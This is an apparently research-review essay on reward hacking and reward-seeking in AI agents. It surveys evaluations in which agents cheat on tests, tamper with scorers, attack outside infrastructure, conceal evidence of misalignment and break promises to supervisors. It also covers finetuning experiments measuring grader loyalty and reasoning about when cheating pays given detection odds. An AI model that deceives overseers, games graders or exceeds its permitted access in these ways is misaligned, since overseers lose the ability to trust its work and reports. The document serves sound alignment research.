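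An agent that maximised its expected score would behave like this. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a failure 0, and cheating that the grader detects −1. Let q be the agent's estimate of its chance of passing honestly, and d its estimate of the chance that the grader will detect cheating. Cheating then has the higher expected score when

(1 − d) − d > q, or q < 1 − 2d

When d is 0.1, the agent cheats whenever its chance of passing honestly is below 0.8. If a harder version of the task lowers that chance from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent switches from honest work to cheating, even though its goals haven't changed.

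A habit of faking results when stuck would also produce more cheating on harder tasks. Another of Thaman's results fits this habit slightly better than it fits the pursuit of reward. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and cheating rose sharply in chains of five, the shortest that included a step the agent could not check for itself. The grader recomputed that step on hidden data, so invented results would fail. An agent that knew this would have had less reason to invent them. But the prompts didn't explain the grading, so the agents may have been planning for a score and wrongly believed that invented results would pass.

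### Agents that go to great lengths

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as getting better results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, Sol concealed exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In both cases, Sol collected information that would help it pass but did not tamper with the scoring.

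The cheating made Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Sol cheated on every attempt at several of the long tasks, so METR had no data left for them after discarding the attempts that involved cheating.

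Some of Sol's other behavior is harder to explain as an effort to pass tests. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealing that evidence doesn't help the model pass a test. It could serve a further aim, such as avoiding a penalty or staying in deployment, but it could also help the model finish any task that an overseer might interrupt.

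The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string called a flag. The rules limit which systems the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that all five models analysed sometimes broke the rules. In one test, which was misconfigured and had no solution, the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

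The same month, Rogero reports, OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they were working on. The agents kept pursuing one outcome and changed their methods when the first ones failed, as a planner would. A simple association like the one that produces special cases can't easily explain this persistence. Among the cheating cases, this one most strongly supports the weak claim.

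This doesn't establish the strong claim that planning aims at the reward signal. AISI's instructions were to find the flag, so an agent that cared only about its assigned task, and too little about the rules, would have done the same. The Hugging Face agents had also had some practice. For over two months, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system to pass messages, and later to gain administrative control. When OpenAI found out, it patched the flaws and continued training. The agents' training may therefore have reinforced some of their methods as well as their aim.

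### What models learn when a loophole is open

Tests of finished models can't show how the cheating arose. Two groups tried to produce it by reinforcement learning, with very different results.

EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on coding problems whose checkers could be exploited. The group varied the training in many ways, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that rise was not hacking, because the weak checkers also passed honest programs that had bugs.

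EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. Both models could find the new exploits about equally well, so the difference must lie in when they use that ability.

The slow learning is some evidence against the argument that training only has to connect a model's planning to a concept of the grader that it already has. If making that connection were easy, hundreds of problems with exploitable checkers should have been enough. But an update can strengthen the connection only on attempts where the model thinks about its checker, and the Qwen models may rarely have done so unless prompted to. Models can learn faster when a loophole is easier to find by chance. Other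 researchers trained a Qwen 3 model with only 4 billion parameters, and within about 100 training steps it learned to replace the function that ran its tests, which it had almost never done before.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML 2026, trained models in four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that the instructions didn't mention. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes. In three of the games, they learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence in their answers, and to copy text that an automatic measure would score well. These tricks all give a grader misleading work to judge. In the fourth game, the environment exposed a score field, and models learned to change the score itself.

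That is reward tampering, and nobody told the models to do it. It is still unclear whether they were pursuing a high score, since training would strengthen any act that earned reward, whatever the model was aiming at. A model that had come to pursue high scores would also look for the score in unfamiliar environments, but the exploits transferred to other tasks only to a limited extent, which is only weak evidence of such a goal. Several of the exploits were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model's answers. This suggests that reinforcement changes something deeper than the exploit's surface form, though it doesn't show what.

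### Whether reward hacking is reward optimisation

Readers often asked Turner whether this cheating had refuted his 2022 essay. He drafted a post conceding part of his prediction, then decided he had nothing to concede. In December 2025 he argued that the term "reward hacking" had misled people, because researchers had used it since 2016 for two different things. One is finding an unintended solution to a task, as an agent does when it hard-codes the answers to unit tests. The other is optimising the reward signal itself. An agent doing this might set its stored reward to the largest number the computer can hold, or search for whatever text its reward model scores highest, even if the text is nonsense. According to Turner, nearly everything people have observed is of the first kind.

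Turner supports this with an experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), who tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of trials, although the function was plainly broken. Turner takes this as confirmation that trained models aren't motivated to tamper with their reward. Supporters of the target view can reply that training had never rewarded this act, so even rare cases show cheating spreading to the reward itself.

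Turner recognises that the experiment tests only tampering. An agent could also optimise reward without tampering, by choosing each action because it expects the action to score well, and he knows of no experimental data on that. He also doesn't think a model's written reasoning would settle the question. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be pursuing reward, or it may be using the word for another goal.

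Some replies to Turner accepted his distinction but questioned how reassuring it was. One reader thought that models such as o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", and that they will do odd things that training never specifically rewarded if these fit their sense of what counts as a solution. Tampering with test code can count, so this version of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it had the chance, or that the drive to solve the task extended much beyond certain kinds of coding. On this account, the evidence is against models being pure reward optimisers, but it suggests that training could make a capable model at least partly a fitness-seeker.

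Another reader brought up an agent that had to minimise a function's runtime and overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. This seems much closer to setting one's own reward than special-casing does, and the reader wondered whether Turner's distinction was natural. Someone else replied that a timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and so lies outside it.

That answer preserves Turner's distinction, but it doesn't make the act harmless. The agent tampered with its reward by Everitt and colleagues' definition, which covers interference with such inputs, but by Turner's it may still not have been optimising reward. The act alone can't show whether it was. If the instruction presents the measured time as the thing to minimise, an agent that takes its instructions too literally has the same reason to change the timer as an agent that wants a high score. In METR's 2025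 tests, agents went on hacking after prompts asked them to use only the intended methods, which makes literal obedience a less convincing explanation for cheating in general.

A reader suggested that coding agents may look uninterested in maximising reward because their rewards are mostly pass or fail. This scoring makes the dispute harder to resolve. No result scores higher than a pass, so an agent that wants the largest possible reward and one that only wants its tests to pass will both stop once the tests pass. A reward with no upper limit might distinguish them, since only the first agent would have a reason to keep increasing it after finishing the task.

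Turner is right that special-casing is poor evidence for the strong claim. But his argument does not refute the weak claim, and agents like those in AISI's tests appear to pursue a rewarded outcome by whatever means they can find. That such an agent would not have tampered with its reward function may matter little to someone who has to rely on its work.

### What a cheating rate can show

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and its older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

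These rates combine acts at different links. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent was careless about everything except the task, and nothing in the example suggests it was thinking about a grader. A model that often did this could have the same cheating rate as one that often edited its own score.

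Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst record on METR's software tasks, but in AISI's hacking tests it attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). If a single strong desire for reward drove the cheating, models would probably rank more consistently across tests, though differences in what each test lets a model exploit could also change the ranking.

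Measured rates of cheating are also uncertain. NIST, the US standards agency, used a transcript-review tool to look for cheating in old test data. It warns that its figures show what the tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". AISI likewise treats its rates as lower bounds. Asking the models didn't help much, since they called their cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. In some cases, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

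*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the detection problem by planting exploits in the tasks, so that a program can reliably identify when an agent uses one. The benchmark also varies how much the prompt reveals about an exploit, to test whether a warning prevents exploits it doesn't describe. This comparison is more informative about motive than a single rate of exploit use. If a warning stopped only the exploits it described, that would suggest the model had learned separate tricks. If it stopped all of them, that would suggest something more general, such as a wish to follow instructions or a fear of being caught.

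The trend in cheating across models is poor evidence of motive, because the score-maximising agent described earlier could cheat more, less or about as often as it became more capable. More capable models find more exploits, but they also have a better chance of passing honestly, which removes the reason to cheat. The observed results are mixed. AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating. Of the studies Rogero collects, one found more cheating in more capable models, except for the GPT family, another found the same except for Claude, and a third found less cheating in more capable models.

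Lower cheating rates in newer models give users more honest work, but they are weak evidence about motive, because changes to the test environment can reduce cheating without changing a model's motives. Thaman tightened the test environments by protecting the grading files, checking each step and restricting which files an agent could read. Cheating across the same 13 models fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

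Developers can also lower the rate of cheating by training a model against the cheating they catch. This might make the model honest, weaken only the habits that the tests trigger, or teach a reward-seeker to expect detection. In the last case, if d in the formula above rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold 1 − 2d falls from 0.8 to zero. The agent then never cheats, however hard the task is, even though its goal hasn't changed.

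METR described Sol's open cheating as partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It added that a test before release can't rule this out, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

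A low cheating rate is not a bad sign. But an honest model and a reward-seeker wary of getting caught would both cheat in under 1% of runs, so a result of 0.8% does little to favour either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same.

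## Whether behaviour follows what the model believes its grader wants

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published an experiment in which they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. The copies should behave alike if the model works purely from habit, but differently if it chooses its actions by what it expects the grader to reward. The size of the difference shows how much the model seeks reward.

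### Changing a belief outside the prompt

The simplest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. When the researchers tried this, some models treated the statement as a test. GPT-5.5 wrote "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" when a prompt stated that graders preferred single quotes. In two comparisons, GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points. After the researchers added one line that hinted at a hidden task, it leaned slightly away from the grader in both.

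The researchers used synthetic document finetuning instead. For each claim they chose, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens, set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict that text, as in pretraining. One document is the script of a video in which an engineer explains that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in one line of Python. Another is the transcript of a staff meeting about a company rule on double quotes. The coding tasks don't mention these preferences, so the model has no suspicious statement to notice.

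The documents describe only what each party wants, and never show an AI acting on it. If they did, the model might imitate that AI, and a change in its behaviour would not show whether it cares about graders.

Marks and colleagues had used the technique in a similar way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, that study instilled beliefs about what reward models prefer, and models then generalised from those beliefs to the matching behaviour. This goes beyond a fixed habit, because learning a fact about a grader changed what the models did. It does not show why a model would act on such a fact.

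### Why one belief is not enough

A model that learns that graders reward list comprehensions may start writing more of them because it wants the reward. Or it may be trying to help the user, having inferred that users like comprehensions too, since graders presumably look for good code. Højmark and colleagues call this kind of inference belief transfer, and it confounded their early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents about an invented EU regulation that favours comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the regulation, and switched to comprehensions for the leadership's sake. The shift was about the same size whichever party the documents described.

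The final design therefore puts two parties in conflict. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops, which build the list step by step. The other copy learns the reverse. A model that only wants to please users now has no reason to follow the grader. The team calls the method contrastive synthetic document finetuning, and uses it with four parties, or "authorities":

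- The grader is an OpenAI program that scores code during reinforcement learning.
- The users are the worldwide community of developers who work with AI coding assistants.
- OpenAI's leadership stands for the developer of the model.
- EU law, in the form of invented regulations, is a control that should matter little to a model writing code.

The authorities disagree about three features of Python code: whether to use comprehensions or for-loops, whether to use single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors and carry on with a fallback or stop as soon as something goes wrong. The researchers chose these features because neither option is the correct one, so a model has little reason of its own to prefer either.

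If R is the share of answers that have a feature f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

where logit R is the log-odds of the feature. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a model that already uses double quotes 90% of the time can't increase its use by more than ten points. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11 and counts as 2.4, while a rise from 50% to 59% counts as only 0.36. The team also adds one imaginary answer of each kind to every count, so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't give an infinite result.

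A simple model shows what the subtraction removes. Let b be the model's ordinary leaning towards f, g the pull of the grader's preference and d the pull of the rival's. The log-odds are b + g − d in one copy and b − g + d in the other, so

Δ = 2 × (g − d)

The ordinary leaning cancels out, as does anything that both copies learn equally, such as a new sensitivity to quotation marks. Δ therefore measures only how much more strongly the grader influences the model than the rival does.

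### Models with a known loyalty

To test whether the measure works, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known loyalties from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For each, they put gpt-oss-120b in a workspace where users, a grader and OpenAI's leadership made incompatible requests, and told it to serve one of these parties. They kept the attempts in which it did so, and had the model rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that party as its own goal. Then they trained a fresh copy on those attempts with the rewritten reasoning.

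On a set of short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three models. When the grader and users wanted different things on comprehensions, the grader-pleasing model's rate differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected result on three other coding evaluations.

The user-pleasing model instead leaned slightly towards the grader over users on those three evaluations. The researchers attribute this more to the model than to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so this training had to work against that tendency, and it seems to have worked less well than the training of the other two models. When asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time. Compared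 with the original model, the user-pleasing model had still moved towards users on all four evaluations.

This is a reasonable defence, but a model trained to please users can still have a gap that favours the grader, so a positive gap in a single model is weak evidence of what training did to it. The documents about graders might also be more convincing than those about users. Comparing the gap in two versions of a model gives better evidence, since both versions learn from the same documents.

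### Four checkpoints of one training run

The main results come from a reinforcement learning run that focused on the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, from early to late in the run. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these involve an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but for these results the team scored only the style of the code.

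Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of users, leadership and EU law grew between the early and late checkpoints. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000 to three decimal places in each case. The gaps among the other three changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew a little too (probability 0.98).

The growth was uneven. For the four original evaluations, the probabilities of an increase were:

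| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic coding exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

On the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader had a probability above 0.95.

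The evidence of growth is weakest in the agentic exercises, which are the closest of the four to a coding agent's everyday work. The researchers don't know why. The exercises may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may rarely recall the documents while doing them, in which case the measure would miss reward-seeking that was there.

### Breaking a promise

Quotation marks are a trivial matter, so the team also tested the early and late checkpoints on a choice between honesty and finishing the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while the leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, an agent can finish its coding task only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool.

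| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap for the late checkpoint is

ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.901 + 2.314 ≈ 4.2

and for the early checkpoint it is

ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) = −0.405 + 1.153 ≈ 0.75

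Swapping the beliefs multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

The 9% figure is perhaps more informative than the 87%. An agent that breaks its promise may just be determined to finish the task, like many of the cheating agents in METR's and AISI's tests. But when the late checkpoint believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept the promise and left the task unfinished, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. An agent that aimed only to pass tests would have no reason to do that. This suggests that the checkpoint was aiming for the grader's verdict, which comes after the tests in the chain from finished work to deployment.

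One transcript from the late checkpoint, which the researchers picked as an example, shows the model reasoning through such a choice. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, but concluded that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down. It made the promise, planning to break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

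The finetuning also had unintended effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what it believed about the grader. If this effect was equally strong in both copies, it doesn't change the gap between them, but it does mean that 40% and 24% aren't the rates that would result from changing only the early checkpoint's belief about the grader. At the late checkpoint, learning that the grader rewards finished tasks left the rate close to its starting level, which would make sense if the model had already assumed this about its graders.

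The test also closely resembles the situations in the documents, which probably made the documents easier to recall. A model might not connect what it had learned about graders to a less familiar conflict.

### Models trained to cheat

If the measure detects an interest in graders, it should give higher values for models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from a different developer. Redwood trained both by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training, so the two models were an independent check.

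The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour on the short Python tasks, in percentage points, for comprehensions against for-loops:

| Model | Before training to hack | After training to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The difference between the two models matches what Redwood had independently told the team, which was that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to the training and reasoned more openly about reward. With only two models, this agreement is mild support for the measure. The other evaluations also mostly showed larger gaps after the training. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task, where the model almost never wrote code to catch errors, so the estimates were very uncertain.

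The documents contained nothing about test files or any other exploit. If Redwood's training had taught gpt-oss-120b only to edit tests, we would not expect the model to follow a grader's Python preferences more closely. The training therefore seems to have strengthened a more general tendency, which is also affected by facts about graders that the model learned later.

The same model also showed signs of narrower habits. When the researchers asked it in an ordinary chat which coding style users prefer, 23 of 96 responses contained no usable answer. In those responses, the model tried to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web or in some other source, although the chat gave it no way to do so. Training had presumably rewarded the model for looking for information about the grader, and the habit persisted in the chat. Training can evidently produce both habits and sensitivity to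 the grader in one model.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes reward-hacking models trained from Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning alone, without being told that hacks existed. These models showed no emergent misalignment. If the same is true of the two models in the belief experiment, developers who tested those two only for broad misbehaviour would have missed a large change in how much the models' behaviour depended on what they believed their graders wanted.

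### A stray hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar result from a much simpler test on the same o3 run. The prompt asks for one kind of number, and a stray field beside the instruction hints that an odd number will earn reward. Because nothing in the task depends on whether the situation is real, the model doesn't deliberate at length about whether someone has staged it. Late in the run, the model followed the hint over the user's instruction more often than it had earlier.

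The model might have followed any conspicuous hint, so the researchers changed the name of the field. The model followed hints about a "score" or "grade" increasingly often as training went on, but ignored hints about a "cost", a "loss" or an "evaluation". The results for "cost" and "loss" fit a model that pursues reward, since a high value of either is bad. The result for "evaluation" fits less well, because a high evaluation is normally good. Training may have tied "reward" and "score" to success more closely than "evaluation", which could explain some of the effect.

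The researchers hid the hint by writing it in a programming language that has only eight symbols and is designed to be almost unreadable. The late checkpoint decoded the hint step by step in its reasoning, then did what it suggested. A learned response to a familiar word can't easily explain why the model made this much effort to find out how it would be graded.

Other variants tested whether the model had misunderstood. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted this, and when warned that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of the cases with the warning, the model convinced itself that the warning was a bluff. The released version of o3, which had probably also gone through safety training, followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint.

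The hint in this environment is in the prompt, so a model may reason about why it is there. Højmark and colleagues wanted to avoid this weakness. When they stated the grader's preferences in the prompt in their own coding tasks, both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late checkpoint did not consistently favour it more than the early one. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while the gap between the grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the developer's or system's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. The team thinks the late checkpoint's growing tendency to reason about tests and oversight interfered with the result. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions.

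That explanation is plausible, but it relies on trusting one method over the other. The finetuning method gave the result the researchers expected and the prompting method didn't, and they had no third measurement of the same checkpoints to show which was right. The result from the toy environment matches the finetuning result, although the hint there is in the prompt.

### Other explanations for the growing gap

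The late checkpoint might respond more strongly to everything it learns from documents. Højmark and colleagues argue against this because the gaps among users, leadership and EU law hardly grew. But by the formula Δ = 2 × (g − d), those gaps would stay small even if all responses strengthened, as long as the three authorities had similar pulls to begin with. Suppose the grader's pull is 1 and every other authority's pull is 0.5. The gap between the grader and users is then 1, and the gap between users and leadership is 0. If a later checkpoint responds twice as strongly to all the documents, the first gap becomes 2 and the second is still 0. The grader's influence would seem to have grown more than the others', although every authority's pull had doubled.

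This explanation works only if the other authorities had some influence to begin with. EU law should have had very little, and users and leadership didn't differ much from it. If all three had almost no influence, most of the growth must be in the grader's influence.

The researchers also tested how well each checkpoint remembered the documents, and all four did about equally well when asked directly who preferred what. But the later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while writing code. On the ten added evaluations, the documents appeared in about 1% of the early checkpoint's longest stretches of reasoning and about 11% of the late checkpoint's. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model recalled a preference correctly. The gap still grew against all three rivals, with a probability of at least 0.997. However, this filter kept at most 1.1%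 of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added evaluations, and none on several, so the comparison is based on few answers from that checkpoint.

When the models recalled an authority's preference while coding, it was nearly always the grader's. In many cases, then, a model may have followed the grader without noticing any conflict, and saying that it chose the grader over its developer would be an exaggeration. But a model that often reasons about what will score well is likely to remember facts about graders. Better recall would then be part of how reward-seeking works, and filtering it out would remove some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

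They ruled out several simpler explanations. The gap still grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length and when they measured it in percentage points. The late checkpoint found the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, by 0.2 to 0.9 points on a 20-point scale across the four authorities. They haven't directly tested another explanation, that a better programmer might think more about code quality, which is closer in meaning to "grader" than to "user" or "law". They suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, the official Python style guide. If the model favoured the guide, the growing gap would look more like an interest in good code.

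Finetuning may also change more than the intended belief. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can use to identify the subject. In the belief experiment, both copies of a model train on the same subjects, so a general bias towards graders and quotation marks should largely cancel out. A bias that links one authority to one style would not, because the copies differ in which style they link to which authority.

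Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, warn more specifically that a model may express a belief without having really taken it in. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief under direct questioning, in related tasks and in debate. If it had really taken the belief in, learning to hack should no longer have made it misbehave in other ways, an effect that inoculation prompts also prevent. But after reinforcement learning on coding problems with exploitable tests, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The documents had also made it somewhat more misaligned before it learned to hack.

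Jose and Stastny think that such documents can add a new association but struggle to replace an old one. A model probably has no strong prior association between graders and double quotes, so the style tests should mostly avoid this problem. In the promise test, the belief that graders reward honesty over finished tasks may have competed with what o3 had learned in training. The belief did change the late checkpoint's behaviour, which is all the measurement requires, but the belief itself may not have changed as cleanly as the two-copy design assumes.

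The evidence of growth comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also finetuned each copy only once. They repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the results stayed within six points. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so entirely new documents might have produced a wider spread, though hardly one as wide as the 78 points in the promise test. The team had to adjust its finetuning recipe many times to get reliable results, so if another laboratory used the method on a new model and found no gap, it couldn't easily tell whether the model's behaviour didn't depend on what its grader wanted or the finetuning had failed.

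### Habit, association and aim

These results rule out the simplest form of the habit explanation. If o3's late checkpoint broke its promise only because a blocked task and a forbidden tool triggered a learned response, both copies would have broken it equally often. But the rate depended on a belief about the grader that the model acquired after its reinforcement learning ended, so that training can't have reinforced a response to this particular belief. It must have left the model with something general enough to use new information about graders.

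An association could produce some of this behaviour without any planning. Suppose reinforcement learning makes the idea of a grader more active whenever the model writes code, and the documents then link that idea to double quotes. Double quotes would become more likely even if the model never compared the results of using them. Few answers in the style tests mention the documents, so many could have come about this way. Association explains the promise test less naturally, because the agent has to make a promise to get the tool and then break it, and in at least some transcripts it weighs what the grader will do. The decoded hint is also hard to explain by association alone.

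Turner's account of what reward does is consistent with all of this, since he accepts that reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward in a model that already has them. In that sense, paying attention to graders is itself a learned habit, though one that involves beliefs and can guide a plan. The results are evidence against the expectation that reinforcement learning leaves only narrow responses to particular situations. They are also some evidence against Turner's prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce reward optimizers, since no one has described any instruction to care about reward in this run. But they don't refute the prediction, because by "reward optimizer" he means a model that reliably puts reward first.

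The experiment can't show that reward is the model's top priority. It compares the grader with three other authorities, and the formula includes only the two influences in conflict. A model might give far more weight to writing correct code than to any of the four. The style tests can't reveal this, because a program works equally well with single or double quotes, so even a slight preference for pleasing the grader could decide the choice. To learn how much reward matters to the model, researchers would have to test it where pursuing reward means giving up another goal.

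The promise test comes closer, since the late checkpoint gave up either its honesty or the finished task, depending on what it believed its grader wanted. Even there, the model may have used the grader's standards to work out what its task was. A student who studies the marking scheme may want the marks, or may take the scheme as the clearest statement of what the assignment requires. Either student would change the essay if the scheme changed, but only the one who wanted the marks would have a reason to alter the recorded mark directly. Højmark and colleagues didn't give their models that opportunity. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model that did tamper with its reward in simulated tests, after training on 80 environments that its developers knew to be hackable. That is stronger evidence of an interest in the reward itself, but it comes from a different model with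 deliberately flawed training.

The results also don't show that reward is a final goal. A model that wanted high scores only to avoid modification would have changed its behaviour when its beliefs changed, too. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by members of the same team, acknowledges that all of the team's findings fit either motive.

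## What models' reasoning and internal activity reveal about graders

The belief experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on what it thinks its grader wants, but not how the model gets from the belief to the action. A model's written reasoning and internal activity can show that it represents its grader and that this representation changes what it does. The target view also requires that the model compare possible actions and that expected reward determine which one it prefers. Researchers have good evidence that models represent graders and some evidence that this affects behaviour, but they know much less about how models rank their options.

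### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

Tabletop game players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya apply the word to language models in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt, even if it is wrong about the grader or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

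A monitor that read the model's reasoning found that metagaming became more common over the o3 run used in the belief experiment. This happened both in alignment evaluations, which give the model a chance to misbehave, and in capability evaluations, which are hard engineering tasks. In the alignment evaluations, explicit remarks that a task looked like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although the model had not yet had any safety or alignment training. Such remarks stayed at zero in the capability evaluations. The model got no better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when asked afterwards, so it may have come to think about tests more readily rather than recognise them better.

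In one test, which pushes the model to falsify readings in a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The rise in that test therefore can't be explained by the model writing more and so mentioning everything, including graders, more often.

The reasoning also depended on the consequences of the score. In another test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. It reasoned about the evaluation more and more as training went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no such increase when they reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. The model was told in both versions that it was in an evaluation, so the mention of an evaluation can't alone have caused the increase. The model seems to have reasoned more about the evaluation when doing well on it would block its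 deployment.

Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments throughout this period, so rewards for hacks are unlikely to explain most of the growth. Thinking about a grader can also help with honest work, for example when an agent correctly guesses that hidden tests will check the format of its output. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is generally useful in this way, and that heavy reinforcement learning will tend to select for it in any sufficiently capable model. It could also have spread because it happened to accompany something else that earned reward.

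More reasoning about graders did not always lead to more misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model privately answers a survey that will determine what powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny the powers if the answers look too power-seeking. The model considered more and more possibilities about what the scenario rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

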